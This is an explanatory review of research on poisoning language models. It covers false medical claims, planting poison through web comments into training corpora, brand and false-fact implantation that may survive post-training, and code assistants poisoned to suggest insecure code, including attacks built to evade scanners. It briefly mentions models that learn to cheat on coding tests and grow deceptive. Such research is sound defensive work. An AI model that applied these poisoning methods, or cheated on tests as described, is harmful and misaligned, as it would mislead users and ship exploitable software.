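The poisoned models matched the clean ones on the tests researchers routinely use to evaluate medical models. These included MedQA, with 1,273 questions from medical licensing exams; MedMCQA, with 4,183 from Indian entrance exams; and PubMedQA, in which models answer yes, no or maybe based on a research abstract. The other two medical tests came from MMLU, a broad academic exam. The team also ran two general tests of language and common sense.

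Language models often favour an answer because of its position in the list, so Alber and colleagues also scored the questions with the options in every possible order and averaged the results.

The exams missed the poison partly because they cover all of medicine, so few of their questions concern the subjects the models had learned falsehoods about. The models may also have been too weak for the exams to reveal any damage. Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, much like the vaccine model, and it scored 24% on a hard science exam where guessing gives about 25%. Poisoning can't lower a score much if it is already at chance. If the medical models were also close to chance, their unchanged scores are little evidence of how well an exam would detect poison in a capable model.

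Evidence from a stronger model suggests that this explanation is incomplete. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that GPT-4o models fine-tuned on poisoned medical data scored close to clean versions on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. These models were poisoned during fine-tuning rather than pretraining, but GPT-4o's scores were high enough to drop substantially.

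The team also tried three common ways of repairing a poisoned model, but none significantly reduced harmful output. They added an instruction to follow the best medical evidence and avoid harmful responses. They gave the model the most relevant of 23 million PubMed abstracts before it answered. They fine-tuned a model on 16,407 medical questions and answers.

The first two failures are weak evidence. The models had no training in following instructions or using retrieved documents, as Alber and colleagues acknowledge, so an instruction to be careful was just more text to continue. The team also tested both methods on the model with the 0.001% dose. Removing the poison's whole effect would have lowered that model's rate of harmful output by only 4.8 points. That difference was barely detectable, so the team could easily have missed a partial improvement. The fine-tuning result is more informative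 because that model had received 100 times as much poison, which left more harm to remove.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Since exams did not reveal the poison, the team built a check on what the model writes. It relies on a knowledge graph, a database in which each fact links two concepts by a relationship, such as a drug that "may treat" a disease. The main experiments used a graph called BIOS, which draws on the medical literature in PubMed. The version Alber and colleagues used has 21,706 concepts and 416,302 facts.

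GPT-4 first extracts the medical claims from a passage and puts each one in the same three-part form. A small model trained on PubMed searches then finds the closest matching concepts and relationship in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". The check passes the claim if the graph contains the resulting fact and otherwise marks it as potential misinformation. A graph mostly records what is true, so the check tests a denial by looking for the positive version. It accepts the claim that aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke because it does not find the positive version in the graph.

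Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025) reports that the team tested the method on 1,000 random passages. The method caught 91.9% of the harmful passages (recall), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (precision). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 85.7%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the precision as 81.3%, but that would produce a different F1 score.

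These figures make the check look better than it is. Alber and colleagues also report that it classified 78.1% of passages correctly overall, which fits the other figures only if about 71% of the passages were harmful. In that case, the check wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless passages. The table shows the results per 1,000 passages, and what the same error rates would produce if only 10% of passages were harmful.

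| Result | Test mix, about 71% harmful | 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 657 | 92 |
| Harmful but missed | 58 | 8 |
| Harmless but flagged | 161 | 508 |
| Harmless and passed | 124 | 392 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 15% |

Flagging every passage in the test would have given an F1 score of about 83%, only slightly below the team's 85.7%. The test was so forgiving that a second graph the team tried, which recognised only about 11% of true relationships, still scored 81.8%.

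NYU Langone says the method works in near real time and on consumer hardware, and its decisions can be explained, unlike those of many detectors. But in its current form it would overwhelm a hospital with false alarms. It also relies on a graph built from literature that includes outdated treatments, and it would treat a new, correct finding as misinformation until someone added that finding to the graph.

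### Getting comments into a training corpus

Victoria Graf and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI followed text from a web page to a finished training corpus to find out whether an outsider could deliver such a dose. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* looks mainly at public comments, which let people add text to sites they don't own. The team took pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, replaced existing comments with their own text and ran the pages through the tools that developers used to build Dolma 3, an open training corpus. For ethical reasons, they didn't post anything on real websites.

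| Stage | Share that passes | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

Of the pages that reach the last three stages, 5.5% pass all three. Multiplying 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% gives an overall success rate of 0.13%, which is why 250 documents would take 190,000 attempts.

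Most of the 190,000 attempts would take almost no effort, because they would end as soon as the attacker saw that the page had no comments. On pages that do have them, about 4% of comments reach the corpus, so the attacker would need to post only about 6,300.

The estimate is too low in other respects. Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems, or 23%, accepted posts without an account. An attacker who used only those pages would have to look at about 820,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. The estimate also doesn't account for spam filters or moderators deleting comments before a crawler arrives. The team confirmed that posting works from start to finish, but on their own copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, set to allow anonymous comments.

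The filters remove most of the comments by rejecting whole pages, not by detecting poison. Pages with their original comments passed at a rate of 7.2%, not much higher than the 5.5% for poisoned pages. Developers could block this route by stripping comments before filtering, or by treating pages with open comment forms as less trustworthy.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is a larger share than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3 (0.067%). But an attacker would have to try every page in the archive to poison that many documents, so the comparison is useful for judging how exposed the data is, not how much of it one person could poison.

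### Why advertisements don't work

The team found that online advertising fails as a way to put text on other people's sites, though it looks easier because anyone can pay for it and the site's owner doesn't approve each ad. It fails because a page usually contains only an empty slot for the ad. When a visitor opens the page, a script runs an auction and fills the slot with the winner's ad.

Common Crawl saves pages without running their scripts, so it records empty ad slots. Of more than a million ad units in the archive, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none were text ads. Graf and colleagues then visited 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run scripts. Most slots filled, but 75.9% of the ads loaded inside a frame from another site, and browsers keep such a frame's contents separate from the rest of the page. Another 5.6% of the units contained readable text, but it consisted of topic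 links generated by Google and stray code, none of it written by advertisers.

This applies to ads that networks place automatically. The team didn't study sponsored articles, which site owners publish as part of the page.

### Rewriting removes backdoors better than claims

Some developers now have a language model rewrite messy web text into cleaner prose before training on it. To test how this affects poisoning, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite several hundred poisoned documents in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3% of them. Random characters meant to teach a model to produce gibberish survived in only 1.2%, and a jailbreak trigger in 6.7%.

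A rewriting model is supposed to preserve meaning and discard noise, and a false claim in fluent English is part of the meaning. If developers rewrote a whole corpus this way, an attacker would need about 280,000 attempts to get 250 documents with a false claim into it, instead of 190,000. For a gibberish backdoor, the number would rise to around 15 million. False claims are therefore easier to get through a modern data pipeline than gibberish, which is among the hardest behaviours to deliver even though it is the easiest to teach a model.

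### Why 250 comments are not enough

The estimate of 190,000 attempts is based on the target of 250 documents from the gibberish experiments, where each document had nearly 1,700 tokens. The comments in the delivery study averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain around 12,500 tokens of poison, only 3% as much as 250 gibberish documents.

The vaccine experiment used a million tokens of false text. To deliver that much in comments of this length, an attacker would need about 20,000 comments to survive every filter, which would mean posting about 500,000 and attempting 15 million pages. Longer comments would reduce these numbers if they survived equally well. An attacker could also publish full articles on their own site, as real propaganda networks do, instead of finding pages that accept comments. Graf and colleagues didn't estimate how many such articles would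 reach a training corpus.

Comments are therefore a realistic way to get some false text into pretraining data. But if changing a model's answers takes as much text as it did for vaccines, the effort is much greater than the headline estimate implies. Less text might be enough for an obscure subject, or in languages with little text online, where Graf and colleagues expect an attacker to saturate the available data more easily.

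### Brand preferences before and after fine-tuning

Graf and colleagues also tried to make models prefer Citroen to Renault, Boeing to Airbus and Pfizer to Moderna by training them on poisoned data, with a separate model for each pair. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers favouring the chosen brand, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. In the test, they compared two answers that were identical except for swapped brand names and recorded which one the model assigned a higher probability.

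The models ranged from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After pretraining, the team ran supervised fine-tuning on clean chat and safety examples. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to the preference for the chosen brand, compared with a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | 0.1% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.1% poison, after | 0.001% poison, before | 0.001% poison, after |
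|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | +11.2 | +2.3 |

Before fine-tuning, the largest model favoured the chosen brand 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning reduced this 19.0-point gap to 2.6 points, or 14% of the original effect. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect.

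Even the remaining 2.6 points may be noise. The three brand pairs had 60 test questions in total, so 2.6 points corresponds to fewer than two questions. The largest model also had nearly the same bias at a poison rate of 0.001% as at 0.1%, which would be strange if the poison were causing it. When the team removed the labels that made the poison look like a conversation, so that it resembled an ordinary comment, the largest model's bias after fine-tuning was slightly negative.

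Model size had a different effect before fine-tuning. At a poison rate of 0.001%, the bias grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. Larger models may learn more from the same text, but the team also trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest model's training data contained 20 times as much poison as the smallest's. This fits the idea that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the data, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the amount from the effect of model size.

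The strongest effects in this study required more poison than comments could plausibly deliver. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's training data would take about 52 million tokens, or a million surviving comments. A rate of 0.001% would take about 10,000 surviving comments, which a determined attacker with automated tools could achieve. That lower rate still moved the untuned model by 11 points.

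### Does a planted belief survive post-training?

Zhang and colleagues had earlier poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data with 50 brand comparisons and 50 false factual ones, such as that Europe is larger than Africa or that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. After supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, the poisoned models still leaned consistently towards the planted answers on both brands and facts. In one sample, the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, called Texas smaller than California and invented areas for both states to support the claim.

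The amount of poison doesn't explain why Zhang and colleagues found a lasting effect and the later brand study found hardly any. Zhang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of poison in total. They appear to have taught all 100 comparisons to the same model, since they list belief manipulation as a single setting when counting the models they planned to release. That leaves about a million tokens per comparison. The largest model in the brand study received about 52 million tokens on a single comparison, but fine-tuning removed most of the effect.

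The format of the poisoned data doesn't explain the difference either. The earlier study presented its false claims as conversations between a user and an assistant. The later study used the same format in its main experiment, and most of the bias still disappeared.

Post-training is a more likely explanation for the difference. The earlier study fine-tuned its models on OpenAssistant, a set of volunteer-written conversations, and on preferred answers from a safety dataset, then used the same data for preference tuning. Graf and colleagues skipped preference tuning and fine-tuned on parts of Dolci, the newer data that accompanies Dolma 3. Preference tuning should have removed more of the poison from the earlier study's models, so the difference may come from the content and quantity of the examples. Modern chat data often teaches a model to weigh both sides when a user asks which brand is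 better, which would cancel out a planted preference. It would do less to correct a false claim about the height of a mountain, and the brand study tested no factual claims.

The two teams also measured different things. With ten test questions for each of 100 comparisons, Zhang and colleagues could detect a small average shift that a test with 60 questions would miss. They counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect after post-training, so a bias of 2.6 points would also count if a larger test confirmed it. GPT-4o generated their test questions in the same batches as the poison, so the questions may have been close paraphrases of it and therefore easier for a poisoned model.

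These differences make the results easier to reconcile, but the studies still disagree about larger models. In the brand study, larger models generally kept less of the poison after fine-tuning, and if that trend continued, a model with 7 billion parameters would keep almost none. The earlier study found a lasting effect at that size and no clear relationship between size and vulnerability to planted beliefs. Applying both post-training recipes to the same poisoned models would show whether the recipes account for the disagreement.

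So far, it is reasonable to believe that planted beliefs can survive post-training, but not that they usually do. Both studies also relied on forced-choice tests, and a small shift in the probabilities of two prepared answers may never show up in what a chatbot writes. *Misinformation Without Triggers* found that even a model that always favours the false answer when asked directly may not act on it. The vaccine study did examine freely written text, but from models that had not been trained as chatbots.

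## When a false fact changes a decision

Researchers usually test for planted beliefs by asking a model about the false claim itself. But people usually want a model to use facts in a task, such as writing a briefing or choosing between options, and the harm comes from the result. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Lin Tian and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney tested whether a model's direct answer predicts what it does when a task depends on the fact. They found that the direct answer is often a poor predictor and can overstate or understate the false fact's effect on the task.

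### A guessing game with a fixed rule

Tian and Rizoiu continued training existing models on short statements about capital cities. The training data for one copy of each model included false statements about certain countries, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The data for the other copy had true statements in the same positions, with the same sentence templates and number of repetitions. Differences between the two copies should therefore come from the false content, not the extra training.

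The test is a game with eight city cards: the true capital, the false one and six others. The model doesn't see the cards. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a country's capital is one of four named cities. A rule then picks the card that best fits the answers. The training data contains no examples of the game and the rule never changes, so a different pick can only come from different answers.

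The researchers take each answer from the model's probabilities rather than from text it writes. They ask about four cities, then about the other four, and record a yes if the model favours "true" more strongly for the first group than for the second. This cancels out any general tendency to favour "true".

Each card has its own pattern of correct answers, and any two patterns differ on exactly four questions. This invented example shows three of the eight cards.

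| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Berlin | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Rome | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Model with one error | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Model with mixed answers | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

The model with one error gets question 1 wrong. Its answers differ from the Paris pattern on one question, from Berlin's on three and from Rome's on five. They differ from each of the other five cards on at least three questions, so the rule still picks Paris.

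The model with mixed answers fits Paris on questions 1 and 5 but Berlin on questions 2 and 6. Paris, Berlin and Rome each differ from the model's answers on two questions, so the rule breaks the tie using the model's confidence. It picks Rome if the model was least confident on questions 3 and 7. A mixture of true and false answers can therefore lead to a city that is neither the true capital nor the planted one.

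### Results across eight models

In the main experiment, each false capital appeared in 1,000 training statements. The table gives averages over five training runs per model.

| Model | Direct questions favouring the false capital | False card picked, after true → false training | Correct card picked, after true → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
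| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The poisoned models favoured the false capital on 95.8% to 100% of direct questions, but false picks in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Too little poison can't explain the small rise, because false statements made up about 35% of the training tokens in the two smallest Qwen models, far more than an outsider could plausibly supply. Even 4,000 statements per country raised false picks by at most 17.2 points in the six models tested.

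Part of the gap comes from how the direct test is scored. The test counts any lead for the false capital, however narrow, so a result of 100% can reflect a slight preference. In a companion experiment with the same training recipe, the false capital's average score was 0.61 in the 0.5B model and 0.57 in the 1.5B model, on a scale where 0.5 is a tie.

The form of the question matters more. When the poisoned 0.5B model had to choose among eight candidate capitals, it chose the false one 94.5% of the time. On a single yes-or-no question separating the true capital from the false one, it leaned towards the false side on only 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for truthfully trained models. Most of the effect had disappeared before the rule corrected any errors. The training seems to have taught the model to complete a sentence about France more than it changed what the model could work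 out about the country.

Counting only false picks also understates the damage. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points while its false picks rose by 10.3, so about 16 points of the loss came from choosing cards that were neither the true capital nor the planted one. In the 0.5B Qwen model, such errors seem to come from mixed answers. Its accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.7% on questions that separated the two capitals but rose slightly on questions that grouped them together. Gemma may have suffered broader damage. In a separate run with only 128 false statements per country, its accuracy fell by 13 points on questions that separated the capitals and by 19 on questions that grouped them, where favouring either capital leads to the same answer.

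### Facts that pass the test

With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest Qwen models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases each, so an auditor who relied on direct questions would have cleared these facts. But these facts accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which false training changed the 0.5B model's pick from the correct one to the planted one, and for 12 of 18 such boards in the 1.5B model. Random variation between two truthfully trained models produced only 3 and 1.5 such changes on average, respectively.

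Passing the test means little because the facts that passed had nearly the same scores after false training as the facts that failed. In the 0.5B model, false training cut the true capital's average lead per token from a factor of about 100 million to about 1.16 for the facts that passed. For the facts that failed, the false capital ended up ahead by a factor of about 1.35.

A false fact can also change a model's answer under one prompt but not another. Tian and Rizoiu asked poisoned 1.5B models for the currency or continent of a country, given its capital. One model, trained to treat Berlin as Chile's capital, correctly answered with the Chilean peso when asked for the currency alone. When asked to name the capital first, it wrote Berlin and then the euro. Across 231 such questions, the models gave the false city's currency or continent 63 times when they named the capital first, and once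 when they gave only the answer. Only four questions met the researchers' conditions for a fair comparison, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The result is still a concern for models that reason step by step, because an intermediate step may introduce a false fact that a direct answer would not use.

### The arson story without its number

Real misinformation usually involves more than one wrong name. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in the Australian state of New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during that season's bushfires. The police had reported legal action, including cautions, against 183 people. They had charged only 24 with allegedly lighting fires on purpose, so the posts inflated the number and changed the accusation.

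Tian and Rizoiu trained a small model on 100 passages from these posts, which made up 1.76% of its training tokens. (The model is Qwen2.5-1.5B according to the paper's appendix, but Qwen3.5 according to the main text.) They trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text, then asked all of them for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Arson arrests appeared as fact in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the posts, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after corrected training. Ten of the 12 prompts didn't mention arson, and 13 of the 15 answers were responses to those prompts.

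Only seven of those 15 answers gave the figure 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so a search for the planted number would have missed more than half of the false accounts. A second experiment varied the number and the accusation separately.

| Wording of the training passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
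| 183 people charged | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The model learned the accusation from the wording, whether or not the number was right. A fact-checker who compared only the figures would therefore approve text that teaches a model the accusation, which is more damaging than a wrong number.

Tian and Rizoiu also asked the models how many people police had charged, and checked whether the answer fell on the correct side of two thresholds, 50 and 100. During training, answers of 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, but wrong threshold decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. The researchers' interpretation is that the model forgot the exact number but still treated it as large. This is only part of the explanation, because wrong decisions also rose under neutral training, from 55 to 68, often because the model answered 133. The effect of the posts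 themselves at the end of training is closer to 18 wrong decisions, the difference between the two groups.

These results come from one small model, one story and three training runs per condition. The number of answers asserting arrests ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12 across runs. The contrast with the controls is clear, but the rate could be quite different for another model or claim.

### Correcting a fact by further training

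If a company removes the source of a false fact from its training data, the model may still repeat the falsehood after further training. In the capital experiments, after 2,048 more training updates on true geography that left out the affected countries, the number of answers naming a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. By contrast, clean training had weakened the language-switching backdoor.

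Training on the correct facts restored the models' direct answers but not their performance in the card game. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced the true statements about 11 countries with false ones, then trained the poisoned models on the true statements. The models went back to preferring the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons, but they picked the correct card in only 10.8% of games, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random picks. Models that had never been poisoned picked the correct card in 88.4% of games after the same corrective training.

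The paper concludes that correction restores the answer but not the decisions built on it. The results in its appendix look more like damage from rewriting the same facts twice than like a false belief that survived correction. Before correction, the poisoned models scored between 81.1% and 93.5% in the game, so the correction destroyed an ability that the poison had left mostly intact. The corrected models picked the planted capital on only 25 of 825 boards. They answered "true" about half the time, whether or not that was the right answer, and did badly even on questions that grouped the true and false capitals together.

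The damage may also be specific to this poisoning method, which replaces true statements with false ones. When the researchers added false statements but kept the true ones, correction lowered the poisoned models' game accuracy only from 88.8% to 82.7%. The poisoning still had some effect after correction. When told to use the false capital, these models did so on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for corrected models that had never been poisoned. The Llama and Gemma results don't settle the question, because correction impaired those models' decisions even without poisoning.

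Supplying the truth in the prompt worked better in small trials. It raised one corrected model's score from 43 of 55 boards to all 55. In the bushfire study, explaining the legal categories removed the claim of arson arrests from all 12 answers, although three still gave a wrong number of charges. Supplying the truth leaves the false fact in the weights, and it only helps if someone knows which fact to supply.

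### How deeply a model can hold a false fact

A model's decisions might match its answers more closely when it has learned a false fact more thoroughly. Safety researchers sometimes plant false facts, for example to see how a model behaves when it mistakes a test for ordinary use. The usual method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains a model on thousands of invented articles, reports and textbook pages that all present the fact as true.

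In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply this method implants a fact. For each of 24 false facts, they trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 such documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They defined a deep belief as one that carries over to related tasks, survives challenges and resembles genuine knowledge in the model's internal activity. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out.

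Most of the implanted facts passed these behavioural tests, and the model usually defended them through four rounds of argument with a second model. It held facts that contradicted basic knowledge less firmly. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

When Slocum and colleagues made the documents less varied but kept the total at 40,000, the model used the fact much less in other tasks, although its answers to direct questions about the fact hardly changed. This could explain much of the gap in the capital game, where the false statements repeated five sentence templates and contradicted facts that most models have learned well. An attacker who published varied articles about a plausible claim might change decisions more than the false statements in the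 game did.

Implanted beliefs typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and the less plausible ones kept getting stronger with more documents. These documents made up half of a short final round of training, so the figures don't show how many an attacker would need in a web-sized corpus. The attacker would not have to imitate trusted sources, because replacing real institutions in the documents with invented ones, or removing them, made almost no difference.

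In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested more directly how false statements compete with true ones. They continued pretraining Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 well-known facts and varied how much of it was false. When 10% was false, the models gave the planted answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50%, the rate was 27% to 33%, and it passed 55% only when at least 90% of the text was false. The abstract's claim that poisoning 50% to 100% of the text flips more than 55% of answers is therefore too strong. Individual answers tended to flip suddenly after long stable periods, so a model tested shortly before a flip could wrongly appear unaffected.

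In the 3-billion-parameter model, Churina and colleagues found that the change was concentrated in the last few of the 36 layers. For some questions, the true answer still ranked above the false one in the middle layers. Copying the internal state of a clean model into a single late layer of the poisoned one restored the correct preference in up to 56.8% of cases, but worked less well when the false preference was strong. This method helps locate the damage but is not a practical repair, since anyone with a clean copy of the model could use that instead.

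Even a planted belief that passes tests of depth may not control what a model learns later. Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) studied models that learn to cheat on coding tests, which can make them deceptive or harmful in unrelated situations. Telling a model in the prompt that cheating is acceptable in this case prevents the wider effect, so Jose and Stastny tried to plant the same idea beforehand with about 56,000 synthetic documents. The model endorsed the idea, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale of misaligned behaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. The planted idea was a value judgment, so factual beliefs may behave differently.

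False beliefs in a model's weights are also harder for a user to spot than false statements in a prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in the instructions of an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model. When the model's answer followed one of these facts, the answer almost always mentioned where the fact came from. Models trained on synthetic documents presented the fact as their own knowledge, which gives a user no hint that anything is wrong.

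### What direct answers can measure

A direct question can show that poison has reached a model, but it is a poor measure of harm. The result also depends on how a tester asks the question and which replies count. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained Llama-3.1-8B on false capitals for 12 countries and asked it to name each one. The model gave the false capital once if only a bare city name counted, and six times if full sentences counted too. When asked to write a sentence about each capital instead, it gave the false one 11 times. A test that compares the model's scores for two prepared answers can also miss a falsehood. For 10 of the 17 false capitals that Llama wrote in reply to one set of questions, the true capital had the higher score.

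Testing decisions instead creates a different problem, because clean models also fail to act on facts they can state correctly. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) describes models that correct a false statement when it appears alone but go along with it inside a routine writing task. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded cases in a simple grid world where a model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and then walked into it. A bad decision is therefore evidence of poisoning only if a comparable clean model does better.

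The comparison model needs the same amount of extra training as the poisoned model. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, a Llama model trained only on true statements answered every direct question correctly but repeated a passage from its training data in response to all 768 decision prompts. Without that control, the same failure in a poisoned model would have looked like an effect of the false facts.

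General benchmarks can fail to detect this poisoning, as they did with the false medical articles. Tian and Rizoiu trained a 9-billion-parameter model to say that the spleen is on the right side of the body instead of the left. The model answered all 12 of their questions about the spleen's position incorrectly, but it correctly answered the only two such questions among MMLU's 14,042.

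## Code assistants taught to suggest insecure code

Insecure code is itself a harmful output, whereas a planted false fact often doesn't change how a model behaves. Insecure code was also the only one of the three harms that appeared often in open-ended tests after the ratings attack, in 60% of answers. Researchers have studied the poisoning of code assistants since 2020, first in tools that complete a programmer's line and later in models that write whole functions.

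An attacker who poisons a code assistant has to plant flaws that leave the program working, whereas a false sentence only has to be believable. If the program is broken, the programmer will notice and fix it or throw it away. Many flaws meet this requirement. A request for code usually describes what the program should do and rarely mentions what it should block, so a safe and an unsafe version can both satisfy it, and the programmer who accepts the unsafe one sees nothing wrong. The damage comes later, when someone else finds the flaw in the finished software and exploits it. An attacker who planted the flaw already knows what to look for.

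### A request with certificate checking switched off

This short Python program asks a bank's server for a list of payments.

```
1  import requests
2  url = "https://bank.example/payments"
3  key = {"Authorization": load_key()}
4  reply = requests.get(url, headers=key, verify=False)
5  print(reply.json())
```

Line 1 loads a popular library for contacting web servers. Line 2 stores the address, and line 3 fetches a secret key that lets the program see the account. Line 4 sends the request with the key attached, and line 5 prints the reply. The flaw is the setting `verify=False` in line 4, which makes the library accept any certificate. The safe version leaves the setting out, because the library checks certificates by default.

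Suppose the program runs on a laptop on a Wi-Fi network that an attacker controls. The attacker intercepts the connection and answers in the bank's place with a homemade certificate. The safe version would stop with an error. The unsafe version accepts the certificate and sends a request that the attacker can decrypt, including the secret key. The attacker can then pass the request on to the real bank and change the amounts in the reply before returning it. The attacker can also use the key later, from anywhere, until someone cancels it.

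A functional test would check that the program returns the right payments. Nobody intercepts the connection during the test, so both versions give the same result. Many tests replace the network request with a stored reply, so no certificate is involved. The unsafe version can even pass where the safe one fails, because companies often run test servers without a valid certificate. This is one reason programmers use the setting on purpose, and why it is so common in the code models are trained on. To catch the flaw, a test would have to point the program at a server with a bad certificate and check that it refuses to connect. The library prints a warning, but a warning doesn't normally make a test fail.

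### The first attacks, 2020 to 2024

Three studies established insecure code as an aim of poisoning. Their success rates are outdated because they come from models much weaker than current assistants. But each study responded to a weakness in the one before, and this sequence explains why later attacks and defences look the way they do.

Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, attacked two tools that suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types. One used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and the other used Pythia, a design that Microsoft had built into its code editor. The team planted three flaws:

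- ECB, an encryption mode that turns identical blocks of text into identical encrypted blocks and so reveals patterns.
- SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for encrypted connections with known weaknesses.
- Too few rounds of computation when turning a password into an encryption key, which makes the password quicker to guess.

The training data came from 2,800 popular GitHub repositories. For each flaw, the team added 800 flawed files, sometimes with as many harmless ones to keep the tool accurate. They report the number of files but no poison rate. After training, the GPT-2 tool always suggested ECB first, which it had never done before. SSLv3 rose from 2.2% of first suggestions to 90.5%, and the low number of rounds rose from 0.6% to 77.4%. Pythia was harder to poison. It suggested SSLv3 first 39.5% of the time and never suggested ECB first.

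The task was close to a forced-choice test, which helps explain the high rates. For ECB and SSLv3, the tool only had to pick one word from a short list of valid options, and ECB was already among GPT-2's top five suggestions before the attack.

Schuster and colleagues also tried to limit the flaw to one victim by linking it to text that appears only in that victim's files, such as a project's name. Their most striking examples used model poisoning, in which the attacker retrains the model directly. In those examples, the tool recommended the flaw with close to 100% confidence in the targeted project and hardly ever elsewhere. When the attacker could only add training data, the GPT-2 tool suggested ECB first in 49.5% of targeted files and 22.0% of other files.

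All of these poisoned files contained the flaw in plain view, so a developer could scan the training data and remove them. For one flaw, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) showed in *TrojanPuzzle* that a rule for Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns, found every such file. They then designed two attacks to avoid this kind of scan. The first put the flawed code in parts of a file that scanners usually skip. The second, TrojanPuzzle, also left out a piece of the flaw, so the complete version never appeared in the training data and the model had to supply the missing piece.

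The team fine-tuned CodeGen, a family of open code models from Salesforce, on 80,000 files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. They planted four flaws in separate experiments and asked for ten completions of each test prompt. With the smallest model (350 million parameters), at least one completion contained the flaw for 41.9% of prompts after plain poisoning, 41.3% when the poison was hidden and 20.4% for TrojanPuzzle. Hiding the poison barely lowered the success rate, while TrojanPuzzle, which leaves out part of the flaw, roughly halved it. Before fine-tuning, the model produced the same flaws for under 4% of prompts on average.

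When the team doubled the amount of clean data and kept the same 160 poisoned files, TrojanPuzzle still succeeded on 20.0% of prompts, another case where the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. In the longest-running experiment, more training on the same data reduced TrojanPuzzle's success from 52.5% after two passes to 17.5% after ten.

The attacks worked best for flaws that programmers already make. The hardest flaw to plant, an insecure way of building web pages, appeared only seven times in the 18,310 repositories the team had collected, while the two easiest appeared 504 and 87 times. Hillel and colleagues later gave a similar explanation for their own insecure-code result.

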